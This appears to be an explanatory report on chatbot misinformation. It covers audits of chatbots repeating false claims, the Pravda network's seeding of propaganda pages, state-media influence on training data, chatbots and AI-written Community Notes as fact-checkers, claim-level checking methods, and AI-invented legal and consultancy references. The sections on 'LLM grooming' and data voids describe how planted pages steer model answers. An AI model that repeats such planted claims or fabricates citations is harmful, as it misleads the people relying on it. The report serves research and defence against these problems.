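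The choice of chatbots also affects the results. NPR tested the six most used in the United States. NewsGuard's audits also include Perplexity and Inflection's Pi, which had the two highest error rates in August 2025, at 47% and 57%. Five of NPR's six chatbots averaged 29% in that audit, compared with 35% for all ten chatbots, based on the individual figures in The Decoder.

NewsGuard tests claims in the month they spread, before many fact-checks exist, but some of the stories in NPR's test were seven months old. The scoring also differs, so an answer like Meta AI's, which affirms a story and then doubts it, is misinformation under NewsGuard's rules but may be only muddled under NPR's. NewsGuard's 35% figure excludes non-responses, although the company sometimes publishes a "fail rate" that includes them. For July 2025, including them raises the result from 20% to 25%.

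### How a false page gets into an answer

*TildeOpen LLM* (2026) recounts that in February 2024 VIGINUM, a French government agency, exposed a network of more than 190 websites that publish pro-Russian propaganda in many languages. Researchers now call it the Pravda network. The sites mostly collect and translate material from other pro-Kremlin sources. NewsGuard counted 3.6 million articles from the network in 2024, which together spread only 207 false claims.

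Planted stories can reach a chatbot's answers in two ways. They may enter the training data and affect what the model learns, which takes months but can influence answers given without a search. A chatbot may also find them through a web search when someone asks a question. This can happen within hours of publication, but a story affects the answer only if the search ranks its page highly enough and the model then treats the story as true.

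Most of the direct evidence concerns search. In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that ten chatbots had repeated the network's claims in 33% of their answers. Seven of them cited particular Pravda articles, according to the news site Nukta, which suggests they had found the articles by searching. Six repeated a false story when asked "Why did Zelenskyy ban Truth Social?" Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, had never launched in Ukraine.

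### Deliberate seeding or a lack of better pages?

NewsGuard described the network as an attempt at "LLM grooming", in which propagandists flood the web so that language models will absorb and repeat their claims. Some evidence points to that intention. The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, counted 182 domains and subdomains in the network and found the sites awkward for people to use. It concluded that the sites were probably meant for software, according to Mezha's *ChatGPT, Meta AI та інші чат-боти брешуть вдвічі частіше*. Nukta also reports that John Mark Dougan, an American it describes as a Kremlin propagandist, said in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI".

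Someone's intention to influence chatbots doesn't show that they succeeded. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) offers data voids as a different explanation for why the pages turn up. A data void is a topic on which a search finds few reliable pages, so unreliable ones fill the results. A planted page denying that Benson is prime minister of country X has to compete with thousands of reports of her appointment. But a page claiming that she bought a particular villa with foreign aid may have no competition, because no journalist had a reason to write that she didn't.

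On 22 April 2025 the researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok 13 questions, four times from Britain and four times from Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Three of the questions were about well-known stories that major news outlets had debunked, such as whether NATO forces were fighting in Ukraine, and none of the 96 answers to these cited Pravda. All the Pravda citations were in answers to questions about obscure details, including five questions taken from NewsGuard.

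One of these was "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" The question in NewsGuard's audit covered the same story but assumed that the ban had happened. The researchers also asked their question a month after NewsGuard had published its findings. Both differences make a correct answer easier to give. Alyukov and colleagues also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full prompts or coding scheme, and for counting answers as repeating a claim even when they flagged it as disinformation. NewsGuard's published rules would class such answers as debunks, but outsiders can't check how its analysts applied those rules.

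The study used only 13 questions, and repeating them 32 times doesn't make the sample large. Gemini gave about 14 of the 21 false answers but never cited a Pravda site. Those errors may have come from other websites, the model's memory or invention, so a shortage of good pages doesn't fully explain them either.

Later work also found that Pravda sites seldom appear in chatbots' answers. Maristany de las Casas found only two links to them in 300 answers. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* reports that the German broadcaster NDR investigated the network's German site, which had published over 800,000 articles in three years. Chatbots cited the network in answering 2 of NDR's 30 questions.

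Models do much worse on data voids, which are topics that mainstream news has hardly covered. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), from the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on such topics. The two models repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in 70% and 71% of 128 answers each. These rates aren't comparable with NewsGuard's, because GDI deliberately chose data voids and counted contested claims as well as false ones.

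The two explanations are compatible, since seeding explains why a false page exists and a data void explains why a search returns it. Alyukov and colleagues doubt that the Pravda network targets data voids, because it republishes almost everything regardless of what other media cover. But a network that publishes millions of articles will fill some voids anyway. The evidence so far counts against the stronger claim that flooding the web has changed how leading chatbots answer questions about well-covered events.

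### State media in the training data

The language of a question can change the answer. In *AI Misinformation Monitor*, Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues (2025) audited ten chatbots in seven languages and found failure rates above 50% in Russian and Chinese, counting both false answers and non-responses as failures. ISD found little difference between English, French, German, Spanish and Italian. NPR tested only in English, so its good result may not hold for people who ask in Russian or Chinese.

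Part of the reason may be what models memorize in training. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, published in Nature, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined how government control of the press affects training data and answers. They first compared CulturaX, an open collection of training text, with media that the Chinese state scripts or curates, and found matches in about 3.1 million of CulturaX's Chinese-language documents (1.64%). Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24% in some cases. Commercial models could also complete distinctive phrases from state media 3% to 10% of the time, which suggests that they had trained on text containing those phrases.

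Waight and colleagues tested whether such text changes a model's answers by further training Llama 2 13B, an open model, on state-coordinated articles. After training on only 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. If the articles had no effect, this figure would be about 50%. The researchers then asked commercial models about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese and English. In a blinded evaluation, nine people rated the Chinese answer as more favourable in 75.3% of comparisons.

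The pattern extended beyond China. In 37 countries where one language dominates, models' answers in the local language were more favourable to the government when the press was less free. This is a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways. In Good Authority, the researchers accept that none of their studies could prove the claim alone, but argue that the studies together make a strong case. The training experiment is the best evidence of cause, but it used one old open model.

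A favourable answer can still be true, so the study doesn't measure the same thing as NewsGuard's audits. But it shows that propaganda can affect a model's memory even if nobody wrote it for AI systems. A government that controls most of the news in a language supplies much of the political text a model learns from in that language, and censorship removes the criticism that would balance it. The Pravda network has no such control over English-language news, and its articles are a tiny part of the English text a model learns from.

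### Keeping the pages out

Developers can remove known propaganda sites before training. The developers of TildeOpen, an open model for European languages, filtered out the Pravda network along with other sites under EU sanctions. GDI suggests keeping a regularly updated list of sites to exclude from search, and Maristany de las Casas recommends that companies block state-attributed sources or label them clearly.

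Language models often don't label information from sanctioned sources. The British think tank Demos tested five models on 50 stories from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a sanctioned organisation founded by the late Russian mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin. According to Lasi.lv's *Mākslīgā intelekta čatboti citē Kremļa propagandu*, 52% of answers rejected the false claims, while 16.6% used the organisation's material in ways that could spread the claims, such as repeating it uncritically. Another 30.9% discussed the topic without disclosing that the information came from a sanctioned source. OpenAI replied that the model Demos had used was no longer in service and had never been part of the public ChatGPT.

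A list of unreliable sites doesn't catch copies of their content posted elsewhere. The Decoder reports that after Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting Pravda sites directly in March 2025, it began to cite the Pravda network's posts on VK, a Russian social media site. In the ISD test, ChatGPT cited an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT that an Azerbaijani website had reposted.

Blocking a false page also leaves the data void unfilled. A chatbot that finds nothing else should tell the user it has no reliable source, but NewsGuard would probably mark that as a non-response and count it in the fail rate. A chatbot can do better by saying where a claim comes from. When the researchers in NPR's test asked how many people had signed a petition for Taiwan's president to resign, ChatGPT answered that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, not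 audited data.

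## Chatbots and automatic systems as fact-checkers

Professional fact-checkers often have to judge a claim before anyone else has written about it. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, tested how well chatbots do this. Over five months from February 2026, it asked ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models about claims shortly before publishing its own articles on those claims, and again afterwards.

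Full Fact recorded 39 major errors, 33 of them before publication and six after. It doesn't give the total number of questions, so readers can't calculate error rates from these counts. Some entries in its lists cover several models, so there were more than 39 wrong answers. The charity accessed the models through the companies' programming interfaces, and the apps might have answered differently.

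Most of the errors concerned pictures and video. ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant. Grok and ChatGPT said that a video of a fire in Glasgow showed Tel Aviv. Four models mistook an AI-generated image of the Earth for a photograph from Artemis II, NASA's flight around the Moon. Gemini 3.1 Pro dismissed real footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-generated. A few errors did not involve images. For example, Grok wrongly denied that the party Reform UK had said it would keep free prescriptions in Wales.

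Five of the six errors after publication repeated earlier ones. ChatGPT and Grok are no longer listed in the entry for the Artemis image, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro still called it real. In the sixth, Grok denied that Zohran Mamdani was mayor of New York, which looks more like a result of outdated training data than a failure to find Full Fact's article.

The drop from 33 to six suggests that the models found Full Fact's articles once they were online. But other outlets may have debunked the same stories in the meantime, and the trial had no comparison group of false claims that Full Fact had not checked.

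### Why an unchecked claim is the hardest

If a fact-checker has already checked a claim, a chatbot only has to find the fact-check and report its verdict. Otherwise, it must check the claim itself. For a picture, that means finding out who first posted it, whether the place and date in the caption are right, and whether an independent witness saw the same thing.

A text search is a poor tool for this work. In the first hours of a false story, the pages that match it best are often the ones spreading it. Good coverage of a real event can also mislead. A search for the Artemis image would return thousands of reliable reports that the mission took place, which make the caption plausible but don't show that the picture is genuine. Finding no debunking doesn't prove much either, because a debunking takes time to write.

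Models have trouble even with claims that experts have already rated. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a study led by Matthew DeVerna, which tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the American fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated over 18 years. The models had to choose among six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", which is much harder than choosing between true and false. Curated evidence helped, but nobody has yet collected such evidence for a new claim.

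Chatbots did better when the charity Full Fact asked about subjects with plenty of published material. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, it asked leading models the same 22 questions, on topics such as voter ID and asylum support, every day for ten weeks. None of the models repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive questions, but they sometimes gave outdated figures as current or stated a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere.

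### "@grok is this true?"

The largest body of evidence on chatbots as fact-checkers comes from X (formerly Twitter), where anyone can tag Grok in a reply and get a public answer under the post. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted 1,671,841 English-language fact-check requests to Grok and a similar Perplexity account between February and September 2025. These made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots.

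Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, put the share at 17.8% of 169,137 exchanges with Grok. They included exchanges in every language and used a language model to classify the purpose of each request, so the two shares don't measure quite the same thing. Most of Grok's replies reached a small audience, and 76.8% of the users in the sample tagged Grok just once.

Renault and colleagues tested the verdicts by comparing them with ratings by professional fact-checkers. The table shows how often two raters gave the same verdict, in an early version of the study and in the September 2026 revision. The later figures come from *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026).

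| Version | Posts | Grok and fact-checkers | Fact-checkers among themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version | 100 | 54.5% | 64.0% |
| September 2026 | 188 | 57.9% | 59.3% |

In the early version, Perplexity agreed with the fact-checkers 57.7% of the time. Both samples are small, and the later figure is only for Grok-3, so the narrower gap doesn't show that Grok improved. The early version also reports that Grok models accessed through the API agreed with fact-checkers more often than the bot on X did. Tests that use the API may therefore overstate how often the answers X users saw agreed with fact-checkers.

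An agreement rate of 54.5% doesn't mean that Grok was right 54.5% of the time, because the fact-checkers also made mistakes or read posts differently. Suppose there are three possible verdicts, and each fact-checker is right with probability h and otherwise equally likely to choose either wrong verdict. If their errors are independent, then

P(two fact-checkers agree) = h² + (1 − h)²/2.

An agreement of 64.0% gives the fact-checkers an accuracy of h = 79%, and Grok's agreement of 54.5% then corresponds to an accuracy of about 65%. The September figures give accuracies of 75% for the fact-checkers and 73% for Grok-3. The assumptions are too simple for real posts, but they show how a gap of under ten points in agreement can correspond to a larger gap in accuracy.

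The two bots also contradicted each other. *@Grok Is This True?* reports that they agreed on 52.6% of the posts that both had rated. On 13.6% of these posts, one bot rated the claim true and the other rated it false.

Grok did especially badly at fact-checking the Israel-Iran war. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) analysed about 130,000 posts and describes how X users turned to Grok in June 2025, when fake footage of strikes was spreading. According to International Business Times' *Grok Shows 'Flaws' In Fact-checking Israel-Iran War*, Grok gave contradictory answers about one AI-generated video of a destroyed airport, sometimes within the same minute. Some replies denied the destruction and others confirmed it, and Grok variously placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran.

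In the 2026 conflict in the Middle East, Grok again sometimes failed to identify manipulated material, according to ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026). In other cases it answered correctly and cited human fact-checkers, including Factnameh. This is consistent with Full Fact's trial, in which the models made far fewer errors once someone else had done the checking.

### What people ask Grok to check

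Tests of chatbots as fact-checkers often use only false stories, so a chatbot that rejects everything scores well. But many of the posts that people question on X may be true.

Wack and Warren examined a sample of requests to Grok from January and February 2026. Grok judged 19,042 of the posts true or false, and 51.4% of those verdicts were "true". To check Grok's verdicts, the researchers had Perplexity's Sonar model judge a sample of 600. Where Sonar reached a conclusion, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. Two models can make the same mistake, but the check makes it unlikely that Grok was simply agreeing with every post.

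Grok declined to give a verdict on only 2.1% of the posts it answered, and rated another 20.0% as mixed. Just 30.4% of its answers named a source or gave a link. Most of the rest referred vaguely to reports or searches, and about one in ten offered no evidence.

### AI-written Community Notes

X also has a slower system for correcting posts, called Community Notes, in which people write short notes and other people rate them. X displays a note under a post only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Wack and Warren found displayed notes on 3.3% of the posts that users had asked Grok about. Half of those notes appeared more than 7.3 hours after the first request to Grok, while Grok's median reply took 59 seconds.

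Contributors can also write notes confirming that a post is accurate, and they wrote 2,981 of these on the posts in the sample, but X never displays them. Someone who doubts a true post can therefore get confirmation from Grok but not from a Community Note.

Since September 2025, AI programs have been able to write notes too. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, built one and ran it on X for three months. Their system examines a post's text, pictures and video, then searches the web and X. If it finds enough evidence, it writes a note and applies quality filters before submitting it. The system published 1,614 notes, which they compared with 1,332 notes by people on the same posts.

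X displayed 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human ones, but this comparison is unfair to the AI notes. AI writers have to wait until enough users have flagged a post, so their notes averaged about half as many ratings, and X's scoring system lowers the scores of notes with few ratings. When Li and Bakker used only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher, 0.21 against 0.18.

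They also analysed all 108,169 individual ratings, on a scale from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful). Neutral and left-leaning raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human ones. For right-leaning raters, the advantage estimated by the same statistical model was only about 0.01. The evidence that AI notes appeal across the political divide is therefore weaker than the overall result suggests.

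Raters judged helpfulness rather than accuracy, so a well-written note with a wrong conclusion could still score well, though a group of raters who disagree politically may be harder to mislead. The advantage was largest on posts about health and conspiracy theories, where authoritative sources exist, and small or absent on posts about AI-generated content. The models in Full Fact's trial also often failed on AI-generated content.

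One research team's system can't represent all AI note-writers. The Columbia Journalism Review found that people rated AI notes helpful about as often as human ones overall, but that quality varied from one AI writer to another. The news site Indicator reports that AI writers' share of notes rated helpful rose from an average of 11% in December 2025 to about 18% in early January. It also cites a working paper by Zhou and Hou, which found that people wrote and rated fewer notes after Grok's launch than expected from the earlier trend. Other changes on X could have contributed.

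DiResta (2026), in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, writes that X runs the six AI writers that dominate the programme. If so, X supplies both the chatbot that answers users' questions and many of the notes that might correct it. People still rate the notes, so rating remains partly independent of the company.

### Checking a text claim by claim

A chatbot's answer can contain dozens of claims, and a single verdict on the whole answer would not show which ones are wrong. Automatic checkers therefore usually divide the text and judge each piece separately.

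A language model might be asked to fact-check this invented sentence about country X: "Benson became prime minister in March, has halved fuel tax and, according to her party, has created 50,000 jobs." The model first splits the sentence into atomic claims, which are statements small enough to be true or false by themselves. It then adds details from the surrounding text so that each claim can be understood on its own. For example, "has halved fuel tax" lacks a government, a country and a date, so a search for those words could return results about a tax cut anywhere.

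Next, the program turns each self-contained claim into one or more search queries and collects the results. A language model, often called the judge, reads the results and decides whether they support the claim. The table shows how the example might turn out.

| Self-contained claim | Evidence found | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Benson became prime minister of country X in March 2026. | Parliament's list of ministers gives 20 March. | Supported |
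| Benson's government in country X has halved fuel tax since March 2026. | The finance ministry's table shows a cut from 40 cents a litre to 30. | Contradicted |
| Benson's party claims that her government has created 50,000 jobs in country X. | A party press release makes this claim. | Supported |

The last step combines the verdicts. The simplest score is

precision = supported claims / all claims,

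which is 2/3, or 67%, for this sentence. The list of verdicts is more useful to an editor than the score, because it shows that the fuel tax needs correcting. The score also gives every claim the same weight. A biography with 19 correct details and one invented murder conviction would get 95%.

### FActScore and SAFE

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) made this approach popular with *FActScore*. They asked models for biographies, split these into atomic facts and had people check each fact against Wikipedia. ChatGPT scored 58%, but it has changed many times since, so that score is only of historical interest. They also built an automatic version, which estimated the models' scores to within about two percentage points of the human results.

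Precision alone rewards saying very little, since an answer with one safe claim scores 100%. In *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024), researchers mostly at Google DeepMind added a measure of how much an answer contains. They chose a number K of supported facts that a user might want and defined

recall = the smaller of S/K and 1,

where S is the number of supported facts. Their final score is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). If a user wants ten facts, the sentence about Benson has a precision of 0.67, a recall of 0.2 and a final score of 0.31.

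The same researchers introduced SAFE, a checker that searches Google instead of relying on Wikipedia. They ran it on about 16,000 facts that people had already labelled for FActScore, and it gave the same label as the human raters 72% of the time. The researchers then examined 100 of the disagreements themselves, siding with SAFE in 76 cases and with the human raters in 19. SAFE also cost less than a twentieth as much as the raters.

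If SAFE and the human raters were right whenever they agreed, these figures would imply an accuracy of about 93% for SAFE and 77% for the raters. That assumption is generous, because both could have made the same mistake. The first version of the paper called SAFE's performance "superhuman". The AI critic Gary Marcus objected that beating crowd workers doesn't make a system superhuman, and that SAFE should be compared with expert fact-checkers. A later version claims only that such systems can outperform crowdsourced raters.

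The comparison was also uneven because the human raters worked from Wikipedia, whereas SAFE could search the whole web, so some of its wins may reflect better evidence rather than better judgement. Experts wouldn't provide a perfect standard either, at least for social media, where the fact-checkers hired by Renault and colleagues agreed with each other only about 60% of the time. However, facts in biographies are usually easier to settle than claims in viral posts.

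### Newer methods

Work since SAFE has concentrated on choosing the right claims and reducing the cost, though ConflictScore extends the method to disputed evidence. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, describe Claimify, a method that first discards opinions and other unverifiable text. It then leaves out any ambiguous sentence whose meaning the surrounding text doesn't settle. The original sentence implied the extracted claim in 99% of cases.

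That result concerns only how sentences are split into claims. A claim can follow from a false sentence, and leaving out ambiguous sentences means some errors never reach the judge.

Checking every claim separately takes many searches and model calls. *VeriFastScore* (2025), by Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, gives a single small model the whole answer and the search results, and has it extract and judge all the claims in one pass. This was 6.6 times as fast as VeriScore, the older pipeline it imitates. The correlation between their scores was 0.94 when comparing models but 0.80 for individual answers, so the faster method is a safer substitute for comparing models than for checking a single article.

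### Where claim-by-claim checking fails

Splitting a sentence into claims can remove the words that make a claim true. If the program drops "according to her party" from the example, the third claim becomes "Benson's government has created 50,000 jobs." If official statistics show only 12,000, the judge will mark the claim as contradicted and the score will fall from 67% to 33%, even though the original sentence reported the party's claim correctly. Qualifiers such as "proposed", "up to" and "in some patients" are just as easy to lose.

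If the claim keeps its attribution, the judge checks only whether the party made the claim. A reader could then mistake a "supported" verdict for confirmation that the jobs exist. A careful checker would test both statements and report the results separately.

A text can also mislead even if every claim in it is true. "Benson took office in March. Two hospitals closed in April" suggests that she closed them. A claim-by-claim checker would pass both sentences even if Adler's government had ordered the closures a year earlier. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, found a similar weakness with biographies that mixed details of different people who shared a name. Each detail was true of someone, so FActScore could rate the text highly even though no such person existed.

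In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) tested automatic fact-checkers on deceptive stories made by rearranging true statements, which changed the apparent sequence of events without adding any false claim. Existing checkers scored below 65% at telling these stories from accurate ones, where guessing scores 50%. Their own method, which also checks the order of events, did better, but it needs a reliable account of when events happened.

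The evidence can also be wrong. A checker that treats search results as true would mark "Costa is prime minister of country X" as supported if it found three copies of the false resignation report. Neither splitting the text more finely nor using a stronger judge that reads only those pages would help.

Finally, the judge can share the writer's errors. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model gets 10% of its claims wrong, and a judge passes 10% of false claims, independently of the writer. Then 1% of claims are false but marked as supported. If the judge instead makes the same error as the writer in half of the cases where the writer is wrong, and misses one in ten of the rest, the figure rises to 5.5%. The risk is greatest when a model checks its own work, since the writer and the judge then have the same memory.

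Using a second company's model reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. During the 2025 war between Israel and Iran, a rumour spread that China had sent military cargo planes to Tehran. According to NewsGuard, as cited by International Business Times, users asked Grok and Perplexity's account on X about it, and both wrongly confirmed it. Anyone who used one bot to check the other would have become more confident in a false story.

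AI judges also have trouble with claims that are partly true. Wack and Warren used Claude Haiku 4.5 to sort Grok's replies into true, false, mixed and declined, and compared its labels with those of two people on 100 replies. When Claude and a person both chose true or false, they agreed 96% to 97% of the time. Across all four categories, Claude agreed with each person on 74% of the replies, while the two people agreed with each other on 84%. Nearly all the disagreements were about whether a reply was mixed, even though Claude only had to label the verdict Grok had already written.

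## Invented references in a consultancy report and in court filings

Readers usually start checking a claim by looking up its reference, so an invented reference leaves the claim unsupported and harder to check. In 2025 the Australian government paid for a report that contained many invented references. Its Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) had hired the consultancy Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, a system that automates penalties for people on welfare. According to DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), the work ran from December 2024 to June 2025.

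Chris Rudge, a welfare law researcher at the University of Sydney, found more than a dozen fabricated points attributed to his colleagues, according to Cyber Daily. A reader from another field would not have had this clue. Tadros and Karp (2025) report in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* that Deloitte had also made up a quotation from a Federal Court judgment. Deloitte removed more than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes from the corrected version. It also disclosed there that it had used Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for running OpenAI's models, according to Fortune (2025).

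Deloitte refunded A$97,587 of the A$440,000 fee, or 22%. The refund figure comes from a party press release, The Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025), but the Finance Department had given it to a Senate hearing. The department also admitted that it learned of the errors from the media.

In emails of 1 July 2025 released by DEWR, the department proposed to send its comments by the end of 2 July, leaving Deloitte the next day to go through the edits. Deloitte dated the final report 4 July, and the department published it on 14 August, according to its statement in Region. The false references were still in the published report. In a letter of apology that October, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed on this occasion". A month later, Fortune reported that a million-dollar Deloitte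 report for a government in Canada also appeared to contain fabricated research.

### Did the conclusions survive?

Deloitte wrote in the corrected version of its *Statement of Assurance* (2025), a shorter companion document, that the changes "in no way impact or affect the substantive content, findings and recommendations". The department kept working on the recommendations. But a critic whom Tadros and Karp quote argued that nobody could trust recommendations from such a report.

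The methods listed in the first version of DEWR's *Statement of Assurance* suggest that Deloitte could be partly right. They include interviews with the department's staff, comparisons with similar programmes elsewhere and a review of academic literature. A finding that the software departs from the department's own rules can be supported without any academic paper, but a finding about what administrative law requires is more open to doubt, especially if it relied on the invented quotation.

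But the critic has a point about more than the footnotes, because outsiders can't repeat private interviews and have to judge them partly by the work they can check, such as the references. The assurance also came from Deloitte, whose own review had just failed. DEWR replaced the report again on 3 February 2026 "to address identified corrections", so the first round of corrections evidently hadn't fixed everything.

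### Courts and fake cases

Lawyers had run into the same problem two years earlier. The first well-known instance, listed in Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases*, is Mata v. Avianca, a New York injury claim against an airline. The claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT because their research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases. They cited at least six decisions that didn't exist. When their opponents and the court questioned these, the lawyers submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written.

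In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000. He also made them write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He punished them both for the original mistake and for standing by the cases after they were challenged.

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, lists court and tribunal decisions that discuss AI use more than in passing and find, or at least imply, that someone relied on hallucinated material. As an exception, he also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, reports that he had listed 2,184 cases by 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them from the United States.

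Vaquill's tally of the American entries has 885 involving people who represented themselves and 587 involving lawyers, and some entries record only a warning. The total is therefore not a count of dishonest lawyers or of penalties. It also doesn't give a rate, because nobody knows how many filings contain AI-written text, and the list omits fake cases that no judge noticed.

A law firm can file AI-generated errors even when its policy requires lawyers to check AI output. City AM's *Elite law firm apologises for AI ‘hallucinations’ in bankruptcy case* reports that Sullivan & Cromwell tells its lawyers to "trust nothing and verify everything" when they use AI. On 9 April 2026, the firm filed a motion in a New York bankruptcy court that misquoted the Bankruptcy Code and cited a nonexistent case. According to Legal Cheek's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises after AI hallucinations appear in court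 document* (2026), the firm apologised and conceded that its lawyers hadn't followed the policy. The opposing law firm found the errors. It had a motive to look for them that a busy colleague may not have.

People can also pick up a fake case without opening a chatbot. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026) quotes a November 2026 Guardian report that a senior prosecutor in England had cited an imaginary precedent to the High Court. The newspaper understood that the precedent came from an AI response generated during an internet search. The Crown Prosecution Service already had reason to be careful, because LawFuel's *Prosecution Lawyers to Apologise for Robot-Written Legal Submissions* (2026) had described two fake cases in the service's submissions that July.

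### Why references are easy to invent

A legal reference has a strict form. Take a real one, which *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) uses to support the point that people without lawyers often don't know AI can fabricate cases:

Al-Hamim v. Star Hearthstone, LLC, 564 P.3d 1117 (Colo. App. 2024).

The citation gives the names of the parties, then the volume (564), the series of law reports (the Pacific Reporter, third series), the first page (1117), the court and the year. A model can learn from other references that the parts come in this order and that Colorado cases belong in the Pacific Reporter. But no pattern connects these parties to volume 564 or page 1117. The model has to have memorised those numbers, as it would a birthday, and most decisions appear in too few texts for it to do so.

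Small error rates add up in references, as they do across the claims in a long news answer. If a model got each of a reference's five parts right 90% of the time (a hypothetical figure) and the errors were independent, 41% of its references would contain at least one error. The incorrect references would look as complete as the correct ones.

Readers also take a full reference as a sign that someone has opened the source. That used to be a fair assumption, since a careless writer had little reason to make up a volume and page number, but a language model produces them as easily as any other words.

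Newer models haven't clearly solved this problem. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a study of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of hallucinated citations didn't consistently fall, and GPT-5.1 did worse than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. Retrieval helps but doesn't solve the problem either. In an evaluation cited in the same paper, research tools made for lawyers hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. Another study found a rate of at least 58% for general-purpose models, but the two studies may have used different questions, so the gap is only a rough guide to how much retrieval helps.

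### Three faults

References can fail in three main ways, each harder to detect than the one before.

| Fault | Example | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| The source doesn't exist | Varghese v. China Southern Airlines, cited in Mata v. Avianca | Looking it up |
| The source exists but doesn't support the claim | A real decision described as holding the opposite of what it held | Reading it |
| The source supports the claim but no longer counts | Roe v. Wade, cited after 2022 for a constitutional right to abortion | Searching for later decisions |

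The second example comes from Miller v. Colorado Department of Revenue, a September 2026 ruling involving a man who represented himself. Greenberg Traurig's *When The Robot Lies* (2026) points out that a misdescribed case passes a quick check because a search finds a real decision with the right name and number.

Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* reports an analysis by the company LawDistrict of 3,609 documented errors, of which 53% were invented cases, 26% misdescribed cases and 20% false quotations. The analysis covers only errors that came to light, and invented cases are the easiest to find, so misdescribed cases could be more common than invented ones in the original filings. If, hypothetically, courts noticed 90% of invented cases and 30% of misdescribed ones, then for every 100 errors in the sample, the filings would have contained about 59 invented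 cases and 87 misdescribed ones.

None of LawDistrict's three categories covers overruled cases, and Charlotin's rule would normally exclude them because they are real rather than hallucinated. Yet language models seem prone to citing them as current law. For nearly fifty years, writers described Roe v. Wade as the law, and a model learns from all of that text, just as it learns from nine years of articles about Prime Minister Adler. Reading the 1973 opinion wouldn't reveal the problem either, because its text hasn't changed. Lawyers use a citator, an index of how later courts have treated each decision, to check whether a case still stands.

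### Deleting the reference and keeping the claim

Lawyers have used Deloitte's defence in court too. *Beyond the Mirage*, from the New York State Bar Association, reports that in a New York appeal, Deutsche Bank v. LeTennier, a lawyer told the judges that the fake cases weren't important to the main issues. The court replied, "They are important to us." According to Vaquill's summary of Couvrette v. Wisnovsky, an Oregon case, the lawyers deleted the fake cases but left the statements of law that had relied on them. The court held that this was not a correction and called it a coverup.

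A law clerk in Mississippi used AI to draft an order against a state law on teaching about diversity. The order cited a nonexistent decision, misquoted the law and attributed declarations to people who don't exist, according to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026). The judge called the errors "clerical" and said they hadn't affected the core reasoning. In October 2026 a federal appeals court disagreed and gave the case to another judge.

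Charlotin told AFP (*Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*, 2026) that some lawyers win despite the hallucinations in their filings because they were right on the merits. Judges can research the law themselves before deciding who is right, but a minister or a welfare claimant can't redo a seven-month review. Arguing that the conclusions are sound despite invented references is therefore a much weaker defence for a consultancy report.

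### Duties, penalties and their effect

The English High Court said in its June 2025 Ayinde judgment that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources before relying on them. According to City AM, a senior judge of that court warned the same year that lawyers could face referral to a regulator, costs orders or even criminal proceedings. Under the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, US lawyers should verify what AI tools produce, and managers are responsible for setting a clear policy.

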